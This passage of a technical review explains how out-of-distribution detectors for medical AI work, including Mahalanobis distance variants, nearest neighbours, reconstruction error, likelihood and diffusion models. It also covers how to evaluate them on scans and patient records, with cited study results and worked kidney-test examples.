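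Using fewer features also reduces computing. Programs that outline organs or lesions on scans produce far larger embeddings than classifiers. González and colleagues could estimate a covariance matrix for about 10,000 features in a few minutes, but the time rose steeply beyond that. A common shortcut is to average neighbouring features. In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) got better results on liver scans than averaging gave by using PCA or UMAP, a method that compresses data while trying to keep similar cases close together.

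PCA can discard the direction that shows a patient is unusual. In the kidney example, the direction in which creatinine and urea rise together accounts for 90% of the variance, so PCA would keep it and drop the other. The patient with high creatinine and low urea is average along the direction that remains, so D² falls from 22.5 to 0. Low-variance directions can matter in real networks too. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) found that these directions gave the best detection for one vision transformer.

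The relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues proposed, keeps every direction and subtracts a second distance:

relative distance to class k = D²_k − D²_0

D²_k is the distance to the mean of class k, and D²_0 is the distance to the overall mean, computed with a covariance matrix that ignores the classes. A feature that varies in the same way in every class adds about the same amount to both terms, so its contribution cancels out when D²_0 is subtracted from D²_k. The subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1.00 in a simulation and from 0.75 to 0.81 in the photograph test.

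The relative distance helps most with networks that have not been adapted to the task. On a pretrained vision transformer, it raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.80. After adaptation, the ordinary distance was slightly better (0.94 against 0.93), perhaps because training had already removed many irrelevant features. For bacterial genetic sequences, however, the relative distance still raised the AUROC after adaptation, from 0.56 to 0.72.

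A serious drawback of the subtraction in clinical use is that it can hide the effect of a new scanner. The scanner may change every image in the same way, and if that change affects only features that don't separate the classes, it cancels out along with the noise. The relative distance is therefore better suited to finding unfamiliar diseases than unfamiliar equipment. It also needs at least two classes, since with one class the two terms are identical and every patient scores zero.

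### Normalised embeddings

The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings, with the same spread for every class. In high dimensions, the embeddings in such a cloud all have nearly the same length (the square root of the sum of squared features). Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the lengths vary much more in many image networks. Inputs with short embeddings then get small distances whether or not they resemble the training data. Plain images, such as a solid black square, often activate the network only weakly, so a detector can mistake them for typical photographs.

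Their remedy is to divide every embedding by its length before calculating the means, the covariance and the distance. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, this reduced the average share of unfamiliar ones accepted from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 networks adapted to ImageNet, although detection got worse for three of them. They also tested 17 sets of artificial images, counting a set as a failure if the detector accepted at least 10% of it. For one network, the number of failures fell from 14 to none.

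*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that the ordinary Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance at detecting brain-wave recordings from which a filter had removed the slow waves. Short embeddings may also explain this failure, because removing part of the signal could have moved the embeddings closer to the average, but this is speculative.

Normalisation discards the embedding's length, so it hides any patient whose embedding is unusual only in length. Janiak and colleagues therefore divide the embedding by its length raised to a power β. A β of 0 leaves the embedding unchanged, and a β of 1 fully normalises it. The best value differed between networks and datasets, and no version of the Mahalanobis distance was reliable on all of them. Their method for choosing β uses only familiar data, so a hospital could apply it without collecting out-of-distribution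 examples.

These remedies can also be used together. In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) used normalised embeddings and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage on prostate MRI, where the reference hospital supplied only 30 scans.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't assume that the reference cases form a cloud of any particular shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) sets out the usual method. The detector first runs every reference case through the network, normalises the embeddings and stores them. For a new patient, it produces a normalised embedding z in the same way, measures the Euclidean distance from z to every stored embedding and sorts the results. The score is the distance to the k-th nearest one:

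r_k = ‖z − z_(k)‖

The choice of k affects which records look unfamiliar. If k is 1, a single corrupted record in the reference set makes similarly corrupted records look familiar. If k is 50, a patient with a rare disease looks unfamiliar when the reference set contains only 20 others with it, because the fiftieth neighbour has to come from outside that group.

Nearest-neighbour distance also dilutes an abnormality in a single feature, because it adds up differences across all features. With 768 independent features of unit variance, before normalisation, the squared distance between two ordinary patients averages 1,536. Shifting one patient by three standard deviations in one feature raises that average only to 1,545.

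Evidence is mixed on whether nearest neighbours beat the Mahalanobis distance. Woodland and colleagues found that nearest neighbours did much better on the liver scans when the embeddings were raw or simply averaged, and took this as a reason to doubt that such embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution. Müller and Hein found that the normalised Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest neighbours on all 44 networks they tested on photographs. The liver comparison used the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, so normalisation may explain part of the disagreement.

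### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. Its first half, the encoder, turns the input x into a shorter list of numbers, and its second half, the decoder, turns that list into a reconstruction x̂. Developers train both halves on reference cases to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. For a new patient with n measurements, the score is the average squared error:

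error = (1/n) Σ (x_j − x̂_j)²

The autoencoder is meant to rebuild familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. A very simple autoencoder for the kidney example compresses creatinine and urea to their average and returns that average for both. It rebuilds the values of the patient at (1.5, 1.5) exactly, with an error of 0. For the unusual patient at (1.5, −1.5), it returns (0, 0), and the error rises to 2.25, as it should. But it also rebuilds (10, 10) with an error of 0, even though both kidney results are ten standard deviations above normal and the Mahalanobis D² is 111.

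Larger autoencoders can fail in the same way. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that they can reconstruct inputs perfectly even very far from all training data. They can also accurately reconstruct inputs that lie between two groups of training cases, as *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) notes. This happens because training rewards them for reconstructing the training cases accurately but doesn't penalise them for doing the same with other inputs. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) argues that reconstruction error should rise as an input becomes less probable under the training data, which requires a different training objective.

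In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) proposed adding the Mahalanobis distance of the compressed numbers to the reconstruction error, which often improved detection. In the kidney example, the distance of the compressed number detects the patient at (10, 10), and the reconstruction error detects the one at (1.5, −1.5).

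### Likelihood

A generative model learns what its training data look like well enough to produce new examples. Many such models also give every possible input a probability density, p(x), which is higher for inputs that are more likely under the model. Developers train the model by adjusting it to maximize the density of the training images. To check a new image, they calculate log p(x) and flag the image if the result is low.

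Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that likelihood can fail completely as a warning that an input is unlike the training data. They trained Glow, a generative model, on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46, and house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 values, so the model rated house numbers as more likely by an average of about 3,300 bits per image.

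Two types of generative model other than Glow also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. The same problem occurred when the training images were clothes and the unfamiliar ones were handwritten digits. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles.

Glow works by transforming an image x into a list of numbers z that should follow a normal distribution. Its log-likelihood has two parts:

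log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The second part corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around the image. For the house numbers, the first part was slightly lower, as it should have been, but the second was much higher. Nalisnick and colleagues then built a version in which the second part was the same for every image, and the house numbers still came out as more likely. They traced this to the average and variance of the pixel values.

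Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, offered the more general explanation that the inputs with the highest density need not resemble the data. With the 768 independent features, density is highest where D² is 0, at a patient who is exactly average in every feature. But real patients have a D² of about 768, give or take 39, and practically none is near 0. A perfectly average patient would therefore get the highest likelihood while being unlike anyone in the reference set. This explanation also fits the observation in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) that the failure is worst for images "simpler" than the training data.

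The proposed remedy is a typicality test, which flags both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. A comparison in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* suggests that both the problem and the remedy apply to medical images. On images from other medical datasets, Glow's likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.35, well below chance, while a score based on typicality reached 0.86.

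### Diffusion models

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to images in small steps, until only noise is left, and teaching a network to estimate the noise at each step. The estimate also indicates how the image would have to change to become more probable. Earlier detectors used these models much like autoencoders, adding noise to a scan, having the network remove it and comparing the result with the original. This takes many runs of the network, and the network sometimes restores the abnormality too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that likelihoods from diffusion models are also insufficient for detecting unfamiliar images.

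That paper instead measured how an image changes as noise enters it, and *Diffusion Trajectories* applied the approach to medical images in 2025. Its detector adds noise in five steps and records the network's estimate at each one. It adds up the five estimates, separately adds up the rates at which they change, and combines the sizes of the two totals into one score. It then checks whether that score is common among familiar images, so either a very low or a very high score can be a warning. The detector doesn't rebuild the scan, and it took 55 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics processor, compared with 940 for a reconstruction method that ran its network 100 times.

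One trained network can also serve several hospitals or tasks, because only the final check has to be fitted to local images. But performance depends heavily on the network's training data. In a test of detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays after seeing only healthy ones, a network trained on microscope images of tissue had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.46 for one trained on everyday photographs and 0.60 for one trained on a mixture of greyscale medical datasets. The 2025 method removed the slow reconstruction, but hospitals still have to find suitable training images.

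### One patient or a whole hospital

All the scores so far describe a single patient. A hospital might also ask whether its patients as a group differ from the reference set, which calls for a distance between populations. The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of two groups:

F² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

Here, tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares individual cases, using a similarity function that is close to 1 for nearly identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. If the two groups come from the same distribution, these terms cancel apart from sampling error.

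A large difference between populations can be almost undetectable in individual patients. Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and a blood test averages half a standard deviation higher at the second hospital. The difference is about eleven times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real, and F² for this test is about 0.25. But the Mahalanobis distance from the first hospital's patients, calculated on this test alone, separates the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.54. Conversely, one patient who is ten standard deviations above the mean shifts the average of a group of 1,000 by 0.01 standard deviations, which no population distance would detect.

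A hospital can therefore use a population distance to decide when to check the model again, but not to identify which patients' predictions may be unreliable. Scoring individual patients requires a different calculation. For example, the Fréchet radiomic distance compares two sets of scans using measurements of texture and intensity, and its developers suggest a Euclidean distance for single scans. Joham and colleagues found that the single-scan version was better at separating difficult hospitals from easy ones than at ranking the scans within a hospital.

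| Method | Needs | Assumes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Mean and covariance of the reference set | Each class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread | Changes in a few of many features; gaps within a cloud |
| Mahalanobis with shrinkage | A weight α, which can come from the data | A simpler covariance matrix is more reliable than the raw estimate | Some unusual combinations of ordinary values |
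| Mahalanobis after PCA | The number of directions to keep | High-variance directions carry the signal | Anything unusual only in the dropped directions |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Labelled cases from at least two classes | Unfamiliar inputs differ in features that separate the classes | Changes that affect all classes alike, such as a new scanner |
| Mahalanobis++ | Normalised embeddings | The length of an embedding is a distraction | Inputs unusual only in length |
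| Nearest neighbours | Every reference embedding and a choice of k | Familiar patients have close neighbours | Changes in a few of many features; errors that also occur in the reference set |
| Reconstruction error | An autoencoder trained on reference cases | The network rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly | Extreme cases that follow a familiar pattern |
| Likelihood | A generative model trained on reference cases | Familiar inputs have the highest density | Simple images of the wrong kind |
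| Diffusion trajectories | A diffusion model trained on suitable medical images, plus familiar images for the final check | Unfamiliar images change differently as noise enters them | Many unfamiliar images, if the training images were unsuitable or too mixed |
| MMD and Fréchet distance | Many patients from both populations | Both samples represent their populations | Individual unusual patients |

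## Testing the detector on medical images

Many tests of distance scores on medical images measure dataset detection, which is how well the score separates images like the training data from images from other sources. Clinicians need failure detection, which is how well the score separates wrong predictions from right ones. But dataset detection is easier to test because it doesn't require the correct answer for each unfamiliar image.

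Testing whether a detector flags unfamiliar images and testing whether it flags wrong predictions give the same result when the model cannot be right. A program that sorts lung tumours into two types will be wrong about any colon tumour, so recognising that a slide doesn't show a lung tumour also catches an error. The two tests can disagree when only the hospital or scanner is new, since the model may still be right. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* argues that for most applications it is unrealistic to test only on images whose correct label has changed. It also describes four research fields that work on detecting failures, each with its own measures and baselines, which makes their results hard to compare.

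### A score that only recognises the hospital

Suppose a model reads scans from 100 patients at each of two hospitals, and the distance score depends only on how each hospital's scanner makes the images look. All patients at the same hospital then have the same score.

| | Distance score | Wrong predictions | Right predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| Hospital B | 2 | 60 | 40 |

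For dataset detection, this score has a perfect AUROC of 1. For failure detection, the AUROC pools the 200 patients and compares each of the 70 wrong predictions with each of the 130 right ones, which makes 9,100 pairs. The wrong prediction has the higher score in 60 × 90 = 5,400 pairs. The scores tie in 10 × 90 + 60 × 40 = 3,300 pairs, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (5,400 + 1,650) / 9,100, or 0.77. Within either hospital, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

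A detector with an AUROC of 0.77 would help someone decide which hospital to investigate first. But if the threshold lies between the two hospitals' scores, the detector flags every scan at hospital B, including the 40 with correct predictions, and none at hospital A, where 10 predictions are wrong. Radiologists at either hospital then can't use the flags to tell which predictions are right.

### Risk and coverage

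Many medical imaging programs outline an organ or a tumour, and an outline is usually only partly correct. The usual measure of its quality is the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the program's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of their two volumes. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, so the error of an outline is r = 1 − Dice. Many papers multiply the score by 100.

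The risk-coverage curve shows how well a distance score sorts such errors. Rank the n scans from the shortest distance to the longest, accept the first k and flag the rest for review. The coverage is the share accepted, k/n, and the selective risk is the average error among the accepted scans. If the score works, the risk is low when few scans are accepted and rises towards the overall average as coverage approaches 100%. The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all values of k:

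AURC = (1/n) Σₖ [(1/k) Σᵢ r₍ᵢ₎], with k running from 1 to n and i from 1 to k

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the error of the scan with the i-th shortest distance. Even a perfect ranking leaves some area under the curve if the program draws any bad outlines. Researchers therefore subtract the area for a perfect ranking, AURC*, to get the excess area:

E-AURC = AURC − AURC*

An excess of 0 means the score ranks the scans perfectly. For example, if four scans have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the selective risks in the perfect order are 0.10, 0.15, 0.27 and 0.40, and their average is 0.229. If the score swaps the two worst scans, the average rises to 0.254, an excess of 0.025. If it ranks the worst scan as the most familiar, the excess is 0.275, because that scan is accepted at every level of coverage.

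Pooling can distort the excess area as easily as it can distort the AUROC. In the two-hospital example, the score is no better than random within each hospital. Yet the pooled excess is about 0.11, compared with 0.28 for a random ranking, when a wrong prediction counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0.

### Ranking scans within a hospital

Joham and colleagues found the same effect in real scans. They used prostate MRI from one hospital to train five copies of nnU-Net, a standard program for outlining structures on scans, and took the majority vote of the five as the outline. They tested this ensemble on 86 scans from five other sources.

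| Source of prostate scans | Scans | Equipment | Average Dice (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUNMC (reference) | 30 | Surface coil, 3 tesla | 92.8 |
| HK | 12 | Endorectal coil, 1.5 tesla | 89.0 |
| UCL | 13 | No coil, 1.5–3 tesla | 86.0 |
| I2CVB | 19 | No coil, 3 tesla | 68.2 |
| BMC | 30 | Endorectal coil, 1.5 tesla | 63.1 |
| BIDMC | 12 | Endorectal coil, 3 tesla | 18.0 |

HK and BMC both used a 1.5-tesla magnet with an endorectal coil, a receiver that sits in the rectum, close to the prostate. The average Dice score was 89.0 at HK but 63.1 at BMC, so the equipment alone does not predict accuracy.

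A second experiment used scans of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The program learned from scans of healthy people. Its Dice was 89.6 on scans of healthy people, 78.9 on scans of healthy people and people with schizophrenia, and 54.6 on scans of elderly people and people with Alzheimer's disease.

Joham and colleagues compared two kinds of score based on the Mahalanobis distance. The shape score is the distance between measurements of the program's outline, such as roundness, flatness and greatest diameter, and the same measurements of the outlines that experts drew on the reference scans. The researchers removed measurements that barely varied, had extreme values or duplicated others, which left six for the prostate and 11 for the hippocampus.

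The other kind of score uses embeddings from DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. DINOv3 produces one embedding for a whole image and one for each small patch. Joham and colleagues tried the whole-image embedding and an average over the patches that overlapped the outline, weighting each patch by how much of it the outline covered. They also tried both with the outline drawn on the scan in semi-transparent orange. The excess areas, multiplied by 100, were as follows:

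| Score | Prostate, pooled | Prostate, within sites | Hippocampus, pooled | Hippocampus, within sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the outline | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| DINOv3, whole image | 6.6 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| DINOv3, whole image with outline drawn | 6.3 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| DINOv3, patches in the outline | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| DINOv3, patches in the outline with outline drawn | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
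| Atlas-RCA | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

On the prostate scans, the whole-image embedding did badly because it mostly captured how a site's scans looked, which is little help in judging whether a particular outline is correct. Drawing the outline on the image made no real difference when the embedding still covered the whole image. Restricting the embedding to the patches in the outline cut the within-site excess from 7.3 to 4.0, and drawing the outline as well cut it to 3.0. The choice of embedding mattered less for the hippocampus, where scans from the two test sites looked alike.

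Pooling also changed which score appeared best. In the pooled results, the shape score was clearly better than the best DINOv3 score for the prostate and worse for the hippocampus. Within sites, Joham and colleagues could not distinguish the two on either organ. Pooling can also hide poor performance at a small site when most cases come from elsewhere. For the hippocampus, 270 of the 320 cases came from the group with the elderly and Alzheimer's patients. The single-scan version of the Fréchet radiomic distance had an excess of 5.5 on the pooled prostate scans but 7.5 within sites.

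Atlas-RCA, an older method, aligns each new scan with every reference scan, copies the program's outline onto the reference scan and checks how well it matches an expert's outline. It had the lowest average within-site excess, but it needs the reference images themselves, and the alignment can fail without warning. The distance scores need only the mean and covariance of the reference features, and their within-site results were statistically indistinguishable from those of Atlas-RCA. However, the samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the within-site excess of the best DINOv3 score on the prostate ran from 1.5 to 4.2.

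Two networks trained on medical images, RadDINO and 3DINO, had no consistent advantage over DINOv3, which is encouraging for hospitals that have to rely on a public encoder. Joham and colleagues did not test a reference set made of scans from the hospital that uses the program, though in principle any scans that the program outlines well should work. They also warn that the results may not carry over to tumours and other lesions, which lack the consistent shape of an organ.

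They recommend reporting both kinds of result, because a team reviewing scans from many hospitals benefits from knowing which hospitals are hardest for the program. The within-site figure is the relevant one for a clinician at one hospital.

### Lungs and livers

Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues (2021) introduced Mahalanobis distance to this kind of program in *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, but their work was closer to dataset detection. They used embeddings from inside an nnU-Net to measure each new scan's distance from the training scans. They report that this distance detects scans that the program outlines badly, and that it did better than softmax confidence and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. But as Woodland and colleagues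 point out, the study did not use outline quality to define which scans were out-of-distribution. The program did worse on scans from elsewhere, so a score that identified those scans would also catch many bad outlines, as in the two-hospital example.

The 2022 extension by González and colleagues added the hippocampus and the prostate. According to Woodland and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance perfectly separated the datasets for both organs. Softmax confidence matched it only on the hippocampus, and dropout only on the prostate. Joham and colleagues took their hippocampus benchmark from the 2022 study, and none of their scores ranked the scans within a site perfectly. Separating datasets perfectly therefore does not solve the problem of finding the bad outlines within each one.

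Woodland and colleagues tested failure detection directly, using programs that outline the liver. They counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score was below 95, because clinicians would rarely need to edit one that scored higher. For one program, which reached 95 on only one scan, they lowered the cutoff to 80. The table gives the AUROC for separating failures from good outlines.

| Program and test scans | Failures | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Softmax confidence |
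|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin UNETR, 27 MRI scans from MD Anderson | 14 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Swin UNETR with more training data, 352 MRI scans from Houston Methodist | 7 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| nnU-Net, the same 352 scans | 349 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| nnU-Net, 248 CT scans, mostly from MD Anderson | 22 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

These results are encouraging for MRI but probably overstate how well the distance scores work. For each program, Woodland and colleagues tried many ways of reducing the features and reported the one with the highest AUROC on the test scans. A hospital could not make that choice in advance. The AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.98 also depend on only three good outlines, since the other 349 counted as failures.

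When failures are rare, even a detector with a respectable AUROC raises many false alarms. For the program with seven failures, a Mahalanobis distance threshold low enough to catch 90% of them also flagged 34% of the other 345 scans, or about 117. The correlation between this distance and the Dice score was only −0.14. It was −0.74 on the 27 MRI scans from MD Anderson, so the relation can be strong within one hospital, but it varied greatly between programs and test sets.

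Without dimensionality reduction, the Mahalanobis distance could not distinguish good outlines from bad ones on the 27 scans. Training scans had an average distance of about 1,200. New scans averaged 1.47 billion when the outline was good and 1.52 billion when it was bad, and the AUROC was 0.48. Woodland and colleagues estimated the covariance from 337 scans, far too few for so many features, so the new scans looked extreme regardless of the quality of their outlines.

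Individual cases show why a large distance only sometimes indicates an error. Woodland and colleagues describe an earlier liver program that produced clinically acceptable outlines on 96% of its test scans. The two scans it outlined badly showed a stent and fluid in the abdomen, neither of which had appeared in its training data. In their own tests, both distance scores were highest for six scans of one patient with a large tumour and parts of the liver missing, but the quality of the outlines on those scans varied widely.

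No method was best for every program. Monte Carlo dropout was the strongest competitor on the 27 scans, where it separated failures from good outlines perfectly. But it needs a program trained with dropout and several runs per scan, so a hospital can't add it to just any product it has bought. Softmax confidence was best for the CT program but did little better than chance, or worse, on the scans from Houston Methodist.

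### Near and far images

Three further studies tested Mahalanobis distance as a detector on images both near to and far from the training data. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) trained a network to sort magnified photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. For unfamiliar images, they used face portraits, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and another collection of skin lesions. The network classified every face as a vascular lesion.

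Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, started with a program that outlines lung tumours on CT. They compared 140 scans of lung cancer with 1,916 other scans. The near out-of-distribution scans showed the chests of patients with blood clots in the lungs or a negative Covid-19 test, and the far ones showed kidney cancer or a healthy abdomen. The program outlined at least one supposed tumour on almost 90% of the 1,916 scans, so in this test detecting that a scan came from a different dataset was almost the same as detecting a failure.

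In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) used microscope slides of the two most common types of lung cancer as the familiar class. The unfamiliar slides included other lung tissue, similar tumours from other organs, and brain tumours. A classifier with labels for only those two cancers would mislabel all of these unfamiliar slides, so the two tests again nearly coincide.

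| Study | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance, near images | AUROC, far images |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 0.58 (other skin lesion collection) | 1.00 (faces), 1.00 (animals and vehicles) |
| Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan | 0.87 (blood clots in the lungs), 0.85 (negative Covid-19 test) | 0.99 (kidney cancer), 0.99 (healthy abdomen) |
| Kahya and colleagues | 0.72–0.80 (other lung tissue), 0.91–0.95 (breast, colon and pancreas tumours) | 0.95 (brain tumours) |

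The near images were usually harder to detect. In Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's test, a distance threshold that accepted 95% of lung cancer scans also accepted 45% and 59% of the two near groups, but only 3% of each far group. Softmax confidence did about as well as distance on the near groups, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.87.

Images far from the training data can still be hard to detect. Kahya and colleagues also tested slides with a different stain, which changes the colours so much that they call these slides "very far". With whole-slide embeddings, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 53% of them at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar slides. With another pathology network, whose embeddings describe small patches of a slide, the AUROC was 0.55, lower than for any of the near or far tumours in the same comparison.

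*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, by Ju, Zhou and colleagues, reports a similar result for networks that match medical images to text. It tested scores based on how well an image matches written descriptions of the familiar diseases. For one medical network, the AUROC for detecting everyday photographs was 0.13, so the photographs usually scored as more familiar than the medical images. Ju and colleagues suggest that the network confidently put nearly all the photographs in one category. An ordinary image-and-text network detected the same kind of photographs almost perfectly, although it could not tell the diseases apart. These scores measure agreement with a description rather than distance from training images, but the result is a reason not to assume that detectors will always catch gross differences.

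The labels "near" and "far" can also mislead. Gutbrod and colleagues, whose benchmarks also test dataset detection, count scans from a new scanner as neither. Kahya and colleagues call uterine tumours far and colon tumours near, because the latter have the same glandular structure as one of the lung cancers. Yet their method, ZIO, was worse at detecting uterine tumours (AUROC 0.94) than colon tumours from the same consortium (0.99).

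ZIO makes a template for each familiar class by averaging the embedding of one example slide with the embeddings of short descriptions of the disease. It scores a new slide by its similarity to the closest template, rather than by the Mahalanobis distance. For non-cancerous lung tissue, its AUROCs were 0.98 and 0.97, compared with 0.72 and 0.74 for the Mahalanobis distance. For rare lung cancers, its AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the Mahalanobis distance. Two features of the comparison may have widened the gap. Kahya and colleagues calculated the Mahalanobis distance from a further network trained on top of the embeddings, not from the embeddings themselves. The non-cancerous slides also came from a different consortium than the familiar ones, so a method could score better by detecting differences in how laboratories prepare their slides.

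Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan improved detection of the near groups by training the detector on examples of unfamiliar scans. Their method, RF-Deep, takes features from regions around each supposed tumour and trains a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to separate lung cancer scans from the others. It raised the AUROCs for the near groups to 0.96 and 0.93. Because the Mahalanobis comparison used features from the same network, they attribute the gain to the examples and the classifier. When they tested the forest on each group without training it on that group, the AUROCs fell to 0.91 for both near groups, still higher than with the Mahalanobis distance. In this test, it failed to flag 26% of the scans with blood clots and 43% of those from patients with a negative Covid-19 test.

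Across these studies, distance scores worked best on images that should never have reached the model, such as an abdominal scan that a hospital's archive sent to a lung program by mistake. A prediction for such an image is almost certain to be wrong, so detecting the image is enough. For near images, a model can be right about an unfamiliar image or wrong about a familiar one. The lung program in Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's study was about as accurate when scans came from other manufacturers' machines or used other image settings, so flagging those scans would mostly have produced false alarms.

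Park and colleagues' network correctly diagnosed 92% of familiar skin lesion images but only 74% of images from another collection, perhaps partly because the mix of diagnoses differed. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis distance flagged only 10% of the other collection. The network misdiagnosed 26% of that collection, so even if it was wrong about every flagged image, at least 16% of the collection consisted of errors that were not flagged. Park and colleagues also converted the distances into a "confidence score" for users. Images inside the threshold scored 90 or more out of 100, so about 90% of the other collection would have received such a score. In a survey of 192 people using simulated results, high scores increased trust in the diagnosis.

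## Testing the detector on patient records and laboratory data

Patient records are harder than scans to turn into a distance score. A scan is a complete grid of numbers that all measure the same thing, whereas a record mixes ages, diagnosis codes, drug names and blood results taken at irregular times, and many of its fields are empty. Developers have to turn the categories into numbers and fill the gaps before they can calculate a distance, and both steps affect which patients appear far from the training data.

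### Mixed data and missing values

If a hospital codes the admitting specialty as 1 for surgery, 2 for cardiology and 3 for neurology, a distance formula places neurology twice as far from surgery as cardiology is, which is meaningless. The usual solution is one-hot encoding, which gives each specialty its own column of ones and zeros. But rare categories then add a lot to the distance. If one in 1,000 reference patients came from neurosurgery, a neurosurgical patient is about 32 standard deviations from the mean in that column. This adds about 1,000 to D², provided the column is unrelated to the other features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) recommends considering the share of categorical features when choosing a detector, because many methods suit only continuous data.

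Whether a test result is missing can reveal something about the patient, apart from the result itself. For example, doctors often order a test for creatine kinase-MB (CK-MB), an enzyme that leaks from damaged heart muscle, because they are worried about the heart or because a protocol requires it. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict which patients will die or return to intensive care soon after leaving it. In the model trained at Amsterdam University Medical Center (Amsterdam UMC), the most influential feature was whether the record contained a CK-MB measurement.

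Recording habits also differ between hospitals. Two of the three Dutch hospitals in that study recorded CK-MB, one as the enzyme's mass and the other as its activity. Dam and colleagues therefore discarded the values and kept only whether a measurement existed. Staff at some hospitals also recorded data more often, most likely out of local habit rather than because their patients were sicker.

Imputation means filling a gap with a plausible value, often the average, and it can make an unusual patient look ordinary. In the earlier kidney example, a patient with creatinine 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and urea 1.5 below it had a D² of 22.5, far above the cut-off of 9.21 that 99% of reference patients fall under. If the laboratory never measured this patient's urea and the software fills in the mean, which is 0 on this scale, D² falls to 1.5² / 0.36 = 6.25 and the detector no longer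 flags the patient.

| Creatinine and true urea | D² with both values | D² with urea set to the mean | D² with urea estimated from creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and −1.5 | 22.5 | 6.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 and 2 | 4.4 | 11.1 | 4.0 |

Filling in the mean can also cause a false alarm. In the second row, urea and creatinine are both raised, as they usually are when kidneys fail, but replacing urea with its mean creates an unusual combination and pushes D² over the cut-off. Software can avoid this by estimating urea from creatinine, here by multiplying creatinine by their correlation of 0.8. But this makes the first patient even harder to detect, because it assumes that the two tests follow their usual relationship. Developers can add a column that records whether urea was missing, though that column would make almost everyone look unusual at a hospital that seldom measures urea.

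Dam and colleagues filled most gaps with the median and used fixed values for features whose absence was informative. Body mass index was missing for 41% of patients in their data. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, filled gaps with the mean. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, removed every patient with a missing value in the features they used. Removing these patients makes detectors easier to compare, but the results provide little evidence of how detectors perform on patients with incomplete records, whom a hospital's detector would also have to score.

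### Patients left out of training

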